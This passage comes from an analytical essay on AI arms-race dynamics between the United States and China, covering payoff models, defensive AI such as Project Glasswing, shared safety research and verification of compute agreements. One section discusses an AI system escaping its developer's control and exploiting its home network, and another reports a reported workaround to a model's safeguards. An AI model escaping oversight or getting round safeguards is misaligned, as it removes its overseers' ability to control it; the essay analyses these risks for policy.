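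The evidence for biological attacks is thinner than for hacking. Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would make biological attacks dramatically easier by the end of that year, and reported that leading AI companies saw the first signs of this. But companies can test whether a model answers questions about pathogens much more easily than they can test whether someone could use the answers to make a weapon, and nobody can run the second test in full. The argument that attackers have the advantage is plausible on general grounds, and it would be plausible even without AI.

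An offensive advantage in biology adds little to a state's payoff for racing alone, because a contagious disease doesn't capture territory and may spread back to the country that released it. The main danger comes from people whom the threat of retaliation doesn't deter. Fearon therefore thinks the United States and China share an interest in limiting the spread of these capabilities, though he expects acting on it to be extremely hard because the same AI is useful for medicine and much else.

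### Defense against an AI that has escaped control

A state that is well defended against its rivals may still be poorly defended against an AI system that no one controls. Nuclear deterrence, for example, works because the attacker has cities that it doesn't want to lose. An escaped AI system has no cities, and a government that threatened to retaliate against it would have to threaten data centers on somebody's territory, possibly its own. Brundage notes that AI systems may not be deterred from escalating in the way that humans are. Fearon says he has no considered view on the danger from AI systems with their own agency, so his chapter isn't evidence that the danger is small.

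Computer security helps protect against both foreign intelligence services and AI systems that humans have lost control of. The OpenAI and Claude Mythos 5 incidents described earlier both involved hacking, which better defenses would have made harder. But an AI system that escapes starts inside its developer's network, where defenses are often weaker, and it may know that network well.

The risk of losing control makes winning the race worth less, but it doesn't make a rival any harder to conquer. The RAND model can show how the two considerations combine, since its trust threshold is *G*/*c*, the value of a head start divided by the shared loss from racing. This table keeps the shared loss at 3 and changes only what the winner can do to the loser:

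| What coming first allows | First | Second | *G* | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little coercion, because deterrence holds | 8 | 4 | 1 | 33% |
| The earlier example | 10 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Conquest | 12 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

In the last row, the stag hunt is almost a prisoner's dilemma. Halving the gap between first and second place halves *G*, which lowers the threshold by the same amount as doubling the shared loss.

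Defenses that worked equally well against rival states and escaped AI could leave the threshold unchanged, because they would reduce *G* and *c* together. Nuclear deterrence reduces only *G*. If Fearon is right, a country that comes second keeps its independence, while both countries remain exposed to an escaped AI that neither can deter. The game is then more likely to be a stag hunt than if conquest or controlling AI were easy. Deterrence would not completely remove the fear of coming second, since *G* also includes any economic and political advantages of a lead.

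## Can AI be made defensive, and can a rival tell?

Better defenses would weaken both reasons to race, so it matters whether a state can get them without alarming other states. Governments can use AI to make many things that only protect, such as software patches, but the models that make them can usually be used to attack as well, so a rival that sees such a model learns little about what its owner intends.

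### What a rival can learn from a weapon

Jervis thinks an advantage for the defense only eases the security dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons nearly abolishes it. If a state can protect itself with weapons that are useless for attack, it becomes safer without making anyone else less safe.

Other benefits follow if defense is at least as strong as offense. States that are content with what they have can recognize each other by the weapons they buy. They also get warning of an attack, because an aggressor first has to build offensive weapons, which usually takes time and is hard to hide. And they can agree to ban those weapons, as President Roosevelt proposed in 1933. He argued that if every nation gave up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, defenses would become impregnable.

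States draw conclusions about each other's intentions from their arms. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain asked why Germany wanted more arms when it was already too strong for anyone to attack. His suspicion of Hitler was justified, but such conclusions make the dilemma worse when they are wrong, and Jervis warns that they often are, because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

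Suppose a state is 70% sure that its rival is holding back on AI, and will hold back itself as long as it is at least 50% sure. It then learns that the rival has built a powerful hacking model, which a racing rival would certainly have done. If a restrained rival would build one only a fifth of the time, the state's confidence falls to 32%, and it races. If a restrained rival would build one half the time, its confidence falls to 54%, and it still holds back. If every state would build one for its own protection, its confidence stays at 70%, but then finding such a model can't help it detect a rival that is racing.

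### Forts, tanks and submarines

Diplomats between the world wars spent a lot of time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this couldn't be done, since a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that even if the line couldn't be drawn exactly, practical people knew that some weapons were well to one side of it.

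Jervis agrees with Simon. His test for a purely defensive weapon is that it can keep an enemy out of your territory but can't enter the enemy's. Few weapons pass completely, but many lean one way:

| | Examples | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly defensive** | Forts, fixed guns, warning systems, a railroad gauge that differs from the neighbor's | They cannot advance into another country |
| **Mostly offensive** | Heavy mobile artillery, weapons that rely on surprise | They break through defenses or work best for whoever strikes first |
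| **Hard to classify** | Short-range fighters, anti-aircraft missiles, most warships | They can guard territory or cover an attack |

France could have used its tanks to stop the German invasion of 1940, but it needed them only because Germany had tanks. Germany would have needed tanks even if France had had none, because it had no other way through the French lines.

Good defenses can help an aggressor too. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would realize that France couldn't enter Germany to help them, and would change their foreign policies.

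Nuclear weapons reverse some of these judgments. When each side is safe because it could destroy the other's cities in retaliation, a shield over one side's cities threatens the other. Missiles on submarines are close to purely defensive in Jervis's view, because they can't find the other side's submarines. A state that wanted to show it had no plans to attack could give up research on hunting submarines, but it might need this research to find out whether its own submarines were safe. Software has the same problem, since the best way to learn whether a system is secure is to try to break into it.

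### Building the defenses first

Rendall and colleagues suggest that steering AI toward uses that favor defenders may be more feasible than restricting what it can do, though they think more research is needed to learn whether this could work for superintelligence. The general idea is sometimes called defensive acceleration. One version gives defenders early access to new models, and another uses AI to write and install software fixes automatically. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous pathogen, and AI might help them catch disguised orders.

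Many of the results would pass Jervis's test. Nobody can break into a foreign power grid with a software fix, and an American company that refuses a suspicious DNA order does China no harm. Vaccines are less clear, because a state that had secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease with less fear of the consequences, much as Egypt's missiles made its attack safer. Publishing the vaccine's recipe would remove most of that worry.

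The models themselves are much harder to classify as defensive or offensive, because designing a vaccine requires a good deal of knowledge about the pathogen, and repairing software requires finding its flaws first.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put one of these ideas into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

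In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries to join the program, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new organizations work in industries such as power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic did not name the countries in that announcement, but it had said in May that it would work with "US and allied governments" to expand the program.

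Finding software flaws was easier than fixing them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its first partners, about 50 of them, found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the opening weeks. Some companies fixed their own software quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

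Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and modify and which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw had barely begun and that its count of patches probably missed some. But it acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

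Two counts from November suggest that the backlog remained:

| Date (2026) | Source of the count | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | Anthropic | 530 serious flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 75 |
| November 9 | VulnCheck | 37,966 findings of all kinds | 217 |
| November 30 | Anthropic, as reported by EconoTimes | 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects | 629 |

The second row comes from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a security company's analysis, and the third from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The counts measure different things (VulnCheck's total, for example, includes 1,654 duplicates and 419 findings that Anthropic later withdrew), but the highest repair rate in the table is 14%. In the model of software flaws described earlier, more effort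 by both sides eventually favors defense only if defenders fix more than half of what they find.

Anthropic also tried to speed things up by skipping its own checks. By late May it had sent 1,129 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. By October it had a tool, OSS Scanner, that sends such reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). VulnCheck objects that the tool makes maintainers do the checking. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 published reports they received did not describe vulnerabilities.

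The delays in repairing flaws may have done little damage so far. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had used. Perhaps most of the flaws were hard to exploit, or attackers didn't yet have good enough tools.

### Did countries outside the program become safer?

Countries with no organization in the program also benefited, because their people use much of the same software. For example, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website, and anyone who installs the fix is safer, whatever country they live in. Anthropic's original confidentiality agreements did not allow its partners to publish the flaws they found, but Anthropic later let them do so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share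 Mythos flaws*.

But nobody in the program has much reason to scan software that only the outside country uses, and an American company now has a model that could find the flaws in it. In November, Anthropic also had more than 30,000 unpublished findings, though many were probably minor or mistaken. The company has a good reason to keep them secret, since criminals could use any unfixed flaw. But a foreign intelligence service could see the list as a collection of ways into its own country's computers, and it cannot check whether an American agency has access to the list.

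The outside country may also have lost some of its ability to attack, because each fix to American software removed a flaw it might have been using to spy or to threaten retaliation. This matters less if it has nuclear weapons, which deter an attack without relying on such flaws.

On balance, countries that run mostly the same software as everyone else probably became slightly safer, while those that rely on their own software probably became more exposed, at least compared with the United States. Both effects are likely to be small as long as so few fixes arrive.

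The American government could reassure a rival by arranging for someone to scan the rival's software and report the flaws to it privately. A state that planned to attack would be giving up flaws it could exploit, so disclosing them would be more reassuring than a promise. It still wouldn't prove much, because a state could disclose a thousand flaws and keep the ten most useful for an attack.

### One model for repair and attack

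When Mythos Preview found the flaw in wolfSSL, it also wrote a working attack. Defenders write such attacks to show that a flaw is real, but a criminal could use the same code to rob people.

An episode in June 2026 suggests that even the American government has trouble telling defensive uses of AI from offensive ones. It ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details, but officials had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said this consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known something it didn't share. If the account is right, the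 government saw preparation for an attack in a request that Anthropic saw as repair work.

Companies partly get around this by checking who is asking. Anthropic already had a program that removed some safeguards for security professionals it had vetted. In October it merged this program with Glasswing and created three levels of access, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*. Vetting may keep a model away from criminals, but it does little to reassure a rival government, which sees only a model that can be used for attacks and a promise about who will use it. The French foreign minister told the interwar negotiators that the only way to tell whether arms were defensive was to examine the owner's intentions. Much the same is true of AI models, but those intentions are what the rival is trying to work out.

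The June order also gave other countries a reason to build their own models. To comply, Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including customers in allied countries. Washington lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. It had also asked OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. A government that wants AI defenses it can count on may conclude that it needs its own leading AI company. Its neighbors could easily mistake that company for an attempt to win the race.

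### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control is unlikely to work for AI in general, but they think superintelligence is an exception. They rely on a theory by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about technologies with both military and civilian uses. In this theory, arms control depends on how easily others can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and if the technology is deeply integrated, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

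The history of arms control has examples of every combination:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles in the 1970s: the superpowers agreed on limits | Warships in 1922 and 1930: the naval powers agreed on limits without inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel: many states accept inspections | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks failed |

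The talks on anti-satellite weapons failed partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Inspectors might have been able to tell repair craft from weapons, but the United States thought they would learn too much about its other satellites. AI models that repair software seem to pose a similar problem.

Katzke and Futerman would put superintelligence in the top left of the table. A project to build it would need the largest data centers, which satellites can see. No economy can depend on it before it is built. They think a government could protect most of its secrets with fairly simple steps, such as keeping the computers that train the system away from those that run military AI. They also expect governments to accept some leaks, because avoiding a race matters so much to them.

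They are probably right that such a project would look different from most civilian AI. A hospital that uses AI to read scans doesn't need a giant data center. But the project would be harder to tell apart from the work of leading AI companies, which also use enormous data centers to build the most capable general systems they can. Satellite images can show how big a data center is, but not whether the next model built there is meant for customers, for overthrowing the balance of power, or for both.

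Long-range missiles were once in a similar position. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space program. The United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964 and asked to inspect both missile and space sites, but the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still launched from well-known pads. The United States then stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. AI today looks more like the rockets of the early 1960s, and its civilian and military projects may not diverge in the same way.

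The claim that superintelligence is not integrated into the economy has a similar weakness. Superintelligence itself isn't, but the data centers, engineers and methods that might produce it also produce commercial AI. Separating military computers from training computers would hide the military's work from inspectors, but they could still learn a company's training methods, which are among its most valuable secrets.

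A rival could also struggle to detect a superintelligence project that relied on automating AI research, a route Katzke and Futerman themselves suggest is possible. A data center running thousands of automated researchers could look from outside much like one answering customers' questions. They acknowledge that a project would be harder to spot if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computation. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

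An agreement could avoid some of these problems by ignoring what a system is for. If it banned all training above a certain size, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would, inspectors would only have to measure the amount of computation. This would also stop companies from building larger commercial models, so the parties would give up much more than under a ban only on weapons. They would give up less under a mutual slowdown, but a rival would have to judge how fast a company was improving its models, which is much harder to observe than a building.

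### Is it safe to share safety research?

Safety research seems like the easiest kind of defensive AI to share. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues think every state has a reason to pass on what it learns about alignment, as the United States did with the locks on its nuclear weapons. If one country solved the problem, others would probably adopt its solution. Rendall and colleagues think cooperation on safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, and suggest bringing more Chinese experts into international meetings on the subject as a first step.

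The RAND model shows how this could go wrong. In the earlier example, safety research that cut the shared loss from 3 to 1 would turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But each country would then get 5 instead of 3 if both raced, compared with 6 if both held back.

Whether the research helps therefore depends on what the countries would have done without it. If they were going to race anyway, each gains 2. If they were going to hold back, and the research makes them race, each loses 1. Suppose that without the research they would either both race or both hold back, and that with it they would certainly race. Sharing then helps only if the chance of a race without it is greater than the new loss divided by the old one:

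| Shared loss after the research (3 before) | Payoff from a mutual race | Sharing helps if the chance of a race without it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 4.1 | 63% |
| 1 | 5 | 33% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 10% |

A small improvement is the most dangerous kind to share if it tips the game into a prisoner's dilemma. A nearly complete solution is almost always worth sharing, because the race it might encourage would do little harm. Someone who thinks the United States and China are already racing should also want to share nearly everything. The risk of sharing is also smaller while AGI is far off, because the threat of retaliation in later rounds could keep both countries restrained even with a shared loss of 1.

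Countries that are already racing may also respond to safer AI by going faster. Suppose that each gains 2 for every unit of speed it has over the other, and that each creates a danger to both equal to half the square of its own speed. Each speeds up until the danger from going any faster would outweigh the gain, which happens at a speed of 2. Neither gets ahead, and together they create a danger of 4. If a discovery then halves the danger at every speed, each will accelerate to 4. Neither will be ahead, but the total danger will rise to 8, so the discovery will leave both worse off.

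If the countries were already going as fast as they could at a speed of 2, the same discovery would instead cut the danger from 4 to 2. More of the benefit would also remain if each increase in speed brought less advantage than the last. So shared safety research helps most when something, such as a shortage of chips or an agreement, already limits how fast countries can go. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, which is another reason for optimism.

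The comparison with nuclear locks is also only partly reassuring. A lock makes a bomb safer to own but no more powerful, whereas a method for getting an AI system to do what its developers want makes the system both safer and more useful, including to an army. Governments could start by sharing research that reveals danger without removing it, such as tests that show when a model is deceiving its developers. Even this carries some risk, because although finding a problem gives both governments more reason to hold back, finding nothing may make both feel freer to race.

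## Can verification reduce the cost of being cheated?

Verification can reduce the cost of being cheated if it exposes cheating early enough for the other state to catch up. It can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. States can already find most very large data centers, but they have no reliable way yet to check what the chips inside are computing. Faster progress in AI would also leave them less time to notice a cheater.

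When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes a design for monitoring equipment, quotes the remark. A government with that worry needs a way to find out what its rival is doing.

### Does inspection change the payoffs?

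Jervis thinks inspection helps when each side is ready to cooperate if it expects the other to. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of later dangers, although even perfect inspection can't guarantee that a rival won't become aggressive later. Splitting one large bargain into small steps also helps, because a state then stands to gain little from cheating once compared with continuing to cooperate. He thinks wars between states content with what they have would be much more common if international politics were not usually a series of small transactions.

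Katzke and Futerman write that verification "doesn't change the payoffs of the game", because each state would still race if the other did. They think it only builds confidence. But they also write that neither state would have a reason to cheat, since the other would see it and start racing too. If so, verification does change what a cheater can expect to gain.

Here is an illustration, using the payoffs from the RAND example with a shared loss of 1. Mutual restraint (CC) is worth 6, racing alone (DC) 7, a mutual race (DD) 5 and holding back alone (CD) 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that the honest state discovers the cheating after a share λ of the race, and that both states race from then on:

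- The cheater gets λ × 7 + (1 − λ) × 5, or 5 + 2λ.
- The honest state gets λ × 3 + (1 − λ) × 5, or 5 − 2λ.

| Share of the race before discovery (λ) | Cheater (DC) | Honest state (CD) | Temptation | Exposure | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never discovered) | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | none |
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
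| 0.1 | 5.2 | 4.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 20% |

If discovery comes before the halfway point, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Earlier discovery then lowers the trust threshold further.

Katzke and Futerman are right in the narrow sense that racing alone for the whole race would still be worth 7, but with verification a cheater can no longer expect to do so. In Powell's terms, verification changes the states' preferences over actions but not their preferences over outcomes. This change matters little if the game is already a stag hunt, as Katzke and Futerman believe, because neither state wants to race alone anyway. But for anyone who thinks the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the change may be the best reason to pay for verification.

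Discovery deters cheating only because a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint. In the RAND model, if cheating is discovered after a share λ of the race, the value of the head start falls from *G* to λ*G*, and the trust threshold becomes λ*G*/*c*, where *c* is the shared loss. If *c* were zero, a state would cheat however quickly its rival could catch it. Verification therefore can't replace the danger of losing control, but it reduces how large that danger must be to create a stag hunt. If *G* is 2, the shared loss must exceed 2 when nobody can detect cheating, but only 0.5 when cheating is discovered a quarter of the way through the race.

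Katzke and Futerman also argue that verification need not be perfect, and the example supports this. Suppose cheating is either discovered a quarter of the way through the race or stays secret. The game is a stag hunt as long as the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If that chance is 80%, however, the trust threshold is also 80%, so each state would still need to be quite confident in the other.

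### When a lead outlasts its discovery

The example assumes that a cheater who races alone for a quarter of the time gets a quarter of the advantage. This assumption is wrong if an early lead compounds, as it might if AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

In the RAND example, a lone racer has a 75% chance of coming first, and equal racers have 50% each. Suppose a state cheats and its rival finds out a quarter of the way through the race, but the early lead still gives the cheater a 70% chance of coming first. Cheating is then worth 6.6, more than the 6 from mutual restraint, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. Discovery deters cheating only if it lowers the cheater's chance of coming first below 62.5%. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face the same problem when one of them speeds up in secret.

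The honest state also can't respond the moment it sees something suspicious. Officials have to decide whether the evidence is real, and engineers have to restart whatever they stopped. This delay counts toward λ. It would probably be longest after a complete halt, when chips may be in storage and research teams may have broken up. A stricter agreement therefore needs faster detection.

### Small steps

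Splitting an agreement into steps limits how long a cheater can race alone. Suppose the states divide the race in the example into ten equal steps and check on each other after each one. A state that cheats in the first step gains 0.1 but then loses 0.9 in the mutual race over the other nine steps. A state that cheats in the last step gains 0.1 and loses nothing, because no steps remain. If both states know which step is the last, each can expect the other to cheat then, which removes the reason to hold back in the step before, and so on back to the first step, as in the RAND model with many rounds.

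*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests one possible sequence. In the first 10 days, states would declare and centralize all data centers with more computing power than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In the next 30 days, they would do the same for data centers with more than the power of 10,000 H100s, then move on to smaller ones.

The drafters would start with the largest data centers and lower the limit over time, because intelligence services could get better at finding smaller sites as it fell. This differs somewhat from Jervis's idea of starting with small steps, since the largest data centers come first. But declaring a data center is easy to reverse, because the state can still go back to using it as it likes. Steps that are harder to reverse, such as dismantling chips, could wait until the earlier ones had gone well.

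### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to find AI chips before they can check how anyone uses them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, that most verification proposals start with chips because large-scale AI needs specialized ones and because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms.

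New chips are the easiest to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits. States could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data center, and in the worst case they could stop production.

Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and smuggled chips are unlikely to have reliable records.

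Satellites can find the largest data centers by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller, because few data centers use 10 megawatts but millions of businesses use as much power as the container.

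Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites with more than about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing an agreement allows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷. This table estimates how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming that each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second:

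| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 790 years |

To exceed the higher limit, a cheater needs a site that satellites have a fair chance of seeing, but the hardware to exceed the lower one fits in a single shipping container. This is presumably why the institute's draft also calls for monitoring any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the lower limit.

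Better algorithms would move the problem from the right-hand column to the left. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett, a researcher at the same institute, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A system that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years at the slowest rate, or in about 20 months at the fastest. A cheater could also split a training run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will work with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals hold even if it does.

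### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where a state's chips are, the simplest thing to verify is that the chips are switched off. A rival's inspectors can confirm that the chips have no power. But switching them off also stops every useful application running on them, so Barnett treats it as a last resort.

Most agreements would let people keep using existing AI, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference (running a finished model) from training (building or improving one).

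*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides this task in two. Inspectors have to check that a data center did the work its owner declared, and that it did nothing else.

For the first part, inspectors could rerun small pieces of the declared work on computers they trust and compare the results. If 5% of the declared pieces were fake and inspectors reran 100 at random, they would have a 99% chance of picking at least one fake. A cheater might still invent data that passes the test, and Baker and colleagues list better defenses against this among the unsolved problems.

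Sensors could help with the second part. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually compute and exchange results in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips could detect this kind of training hidden within declared inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses finer measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. This laboratory work is promising, but a government determined to cheat would try to disguise its training, perhaps by letting the chips work out of step.

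False alarms are another problem. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from a mixture of signals. It also warns that power use alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that as of April no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

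Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of both permitted and forbidden jobs, and one job in 1,000 is forbidden. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would flag 95 of the 100 forbidden ones along with 4,995 permitted ones. Inspectors could reduce the errors by watching a suspicious job longer, since a large training run lasts for weeks or months.

If an agreement collapsed at the first alarm, a 2% chance of a false alarm each month would give it a 52% chance of collapsing within three years, even if both states were honest. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the suspect cluster. These stages protect honest states but give a cheater more time.

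Security features built into the chips could provide the most direct evidence, by recording what each chip runs and signing the record. Some leading chips already have such features, but they are not secure enough to rely on against a hostile government. Intel counted 55 flaws disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Nobody can repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

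Separate devices would be easier to replace. Network taps, for example, could record a sample of the data passing between chips. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and build devices like these in as little as several months, but a thorough system could need one for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Is it ready? |
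|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registries and export records | Who bought the chips | Smuggled chips, and what any chip computes | Partly: many records exist, but states would have to combine and check them |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centers | Small or disguised sites | Yes |
| Inspectors and cameras | How many chips a declared site has, and whether they are on | Undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute | Yes, with a state's consent |
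| Power sensors | Signs of undeclared training | Disguised or small-scale training | In the laboratory |
| Network taps and reruns | Whether chips did the declared work | Some faked results | Needs development |
| Security features in chips | What each chip ran | Anything a hacker can hide | Features exist but are too weak |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any violation that enough people know about | Small, loyal teams | Yes, but reliability is unknown |

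Harack and colleagues reach a similar judgment about the whole system. In July 2025 they thought states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. But they expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after that effort.

### Relying on people

Whistleblowers can expose a secret project without any new technology. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 named by Google for Gemini. If a secret project needed 200 people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did, compared with 18% for a project of 20 people.

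A government would choose people it trusted and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. They will probably also fall as AI takes over more of the research and projects need fewer people. Baker and colleagues still expect people to be involved in some work, such as building and maintaining data centers.

Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each had a 40% chance of exposing a violation, and their failures were independent, together they would have a 78% chance. In the earlier example, that would be enough to create a stag hunt if the exposure came within the first quarter of the race. But a cheater would choose the violation that is hardest to detect. Excellent sensors in declared data centers would help little if the cheater could easily build a hidden one.

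### What else the inspectors would learn

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman discuss, explains why states sign so few arms agreements even though arms are expensive. A state can't trust an agreement unless its inspectors see enough to know that the other side is complying, but what they see may also help that state attack. If inspection reveals too much, the inspected state would rather pay for an arms race.

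The example can show both failures. Each state's payoff is 1 higher under mutual restraint than in a mutual race, so neither will accept inspections that lower its payoff by more than 1 through lost secrets. Suppose that thorough inspections would expose cheating after a quarter of the race but reduce each state's payoff by 1.2, while lighter ones would reduce it by only 0.3 but take 60% of the race to expose cheating. The states would refuse the thorough inspections and cheat under the lighter ones.

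A greater danger makes agreement easier. If the shared loss from racing were 3 instead of 1, the states would accept either kind of inspection and would have no reason to cheat under either. This is why Katzke and Futerman expect governments to accept some leaks.

Harack and colleagues give several examples of the conflict. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would learn things about his security forces that foreign powers could use against him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might have learned companies' trade secrets. The great powers signed it anyway, in part because they doubted secret violations would seriously threaten them. But they did not agree to ban chemical weapons until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades.

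States could do without verification for biological weapons because they thought holding back alone, which Jervis calls CD, would do them little harm. Few governments that expect AI to be decisive would think the same about AI. But states sometimes reveal sensitive facts when they have enough to gain. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

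With AI, the secrets include companies' models and training methods, which a rival could copy, and the locations of chips that armed forces use. Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without showing them to the other side:

1. Devices in a data center produce a short code from the data, programs and models it uses. The code doesn't reveal them, but the owner can't later substitute different ones without changing it.
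2. The owner sends the originals in encrypted form to a neutral data center, which both states have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the codes, then run tests to see whether the work followed the rules.
4. Only the result leaves the building, for example a pass or a fail.

Neither state would see the other's models or secret tests. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers a design for one of the missing parts, a gateway device that records a cluster's network traffic in a way both sides could trust. The UK AI Security Institute has also tried testing AI models confidentially with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features that some chips already have.

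These trials were much easier than the real task, because Anthropic and the British government were not trying to steal from each other. Two rival governments would have to trust a building that holds both sides' most valuable secrets. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about hidden functions in an Nvidia chip, and American officials about a Huawei one. The plan might greatly reduce the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, but nobody has shown that it would withstand a serious attack.

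### How quickly must detection work?

Nuclear inspectors use break-out time, which is roughly how long a state would need to build a weapon, to help decide how often they have to check. The equivalent for AI is how long a cheater would need to gain a lead that the other side can't close.

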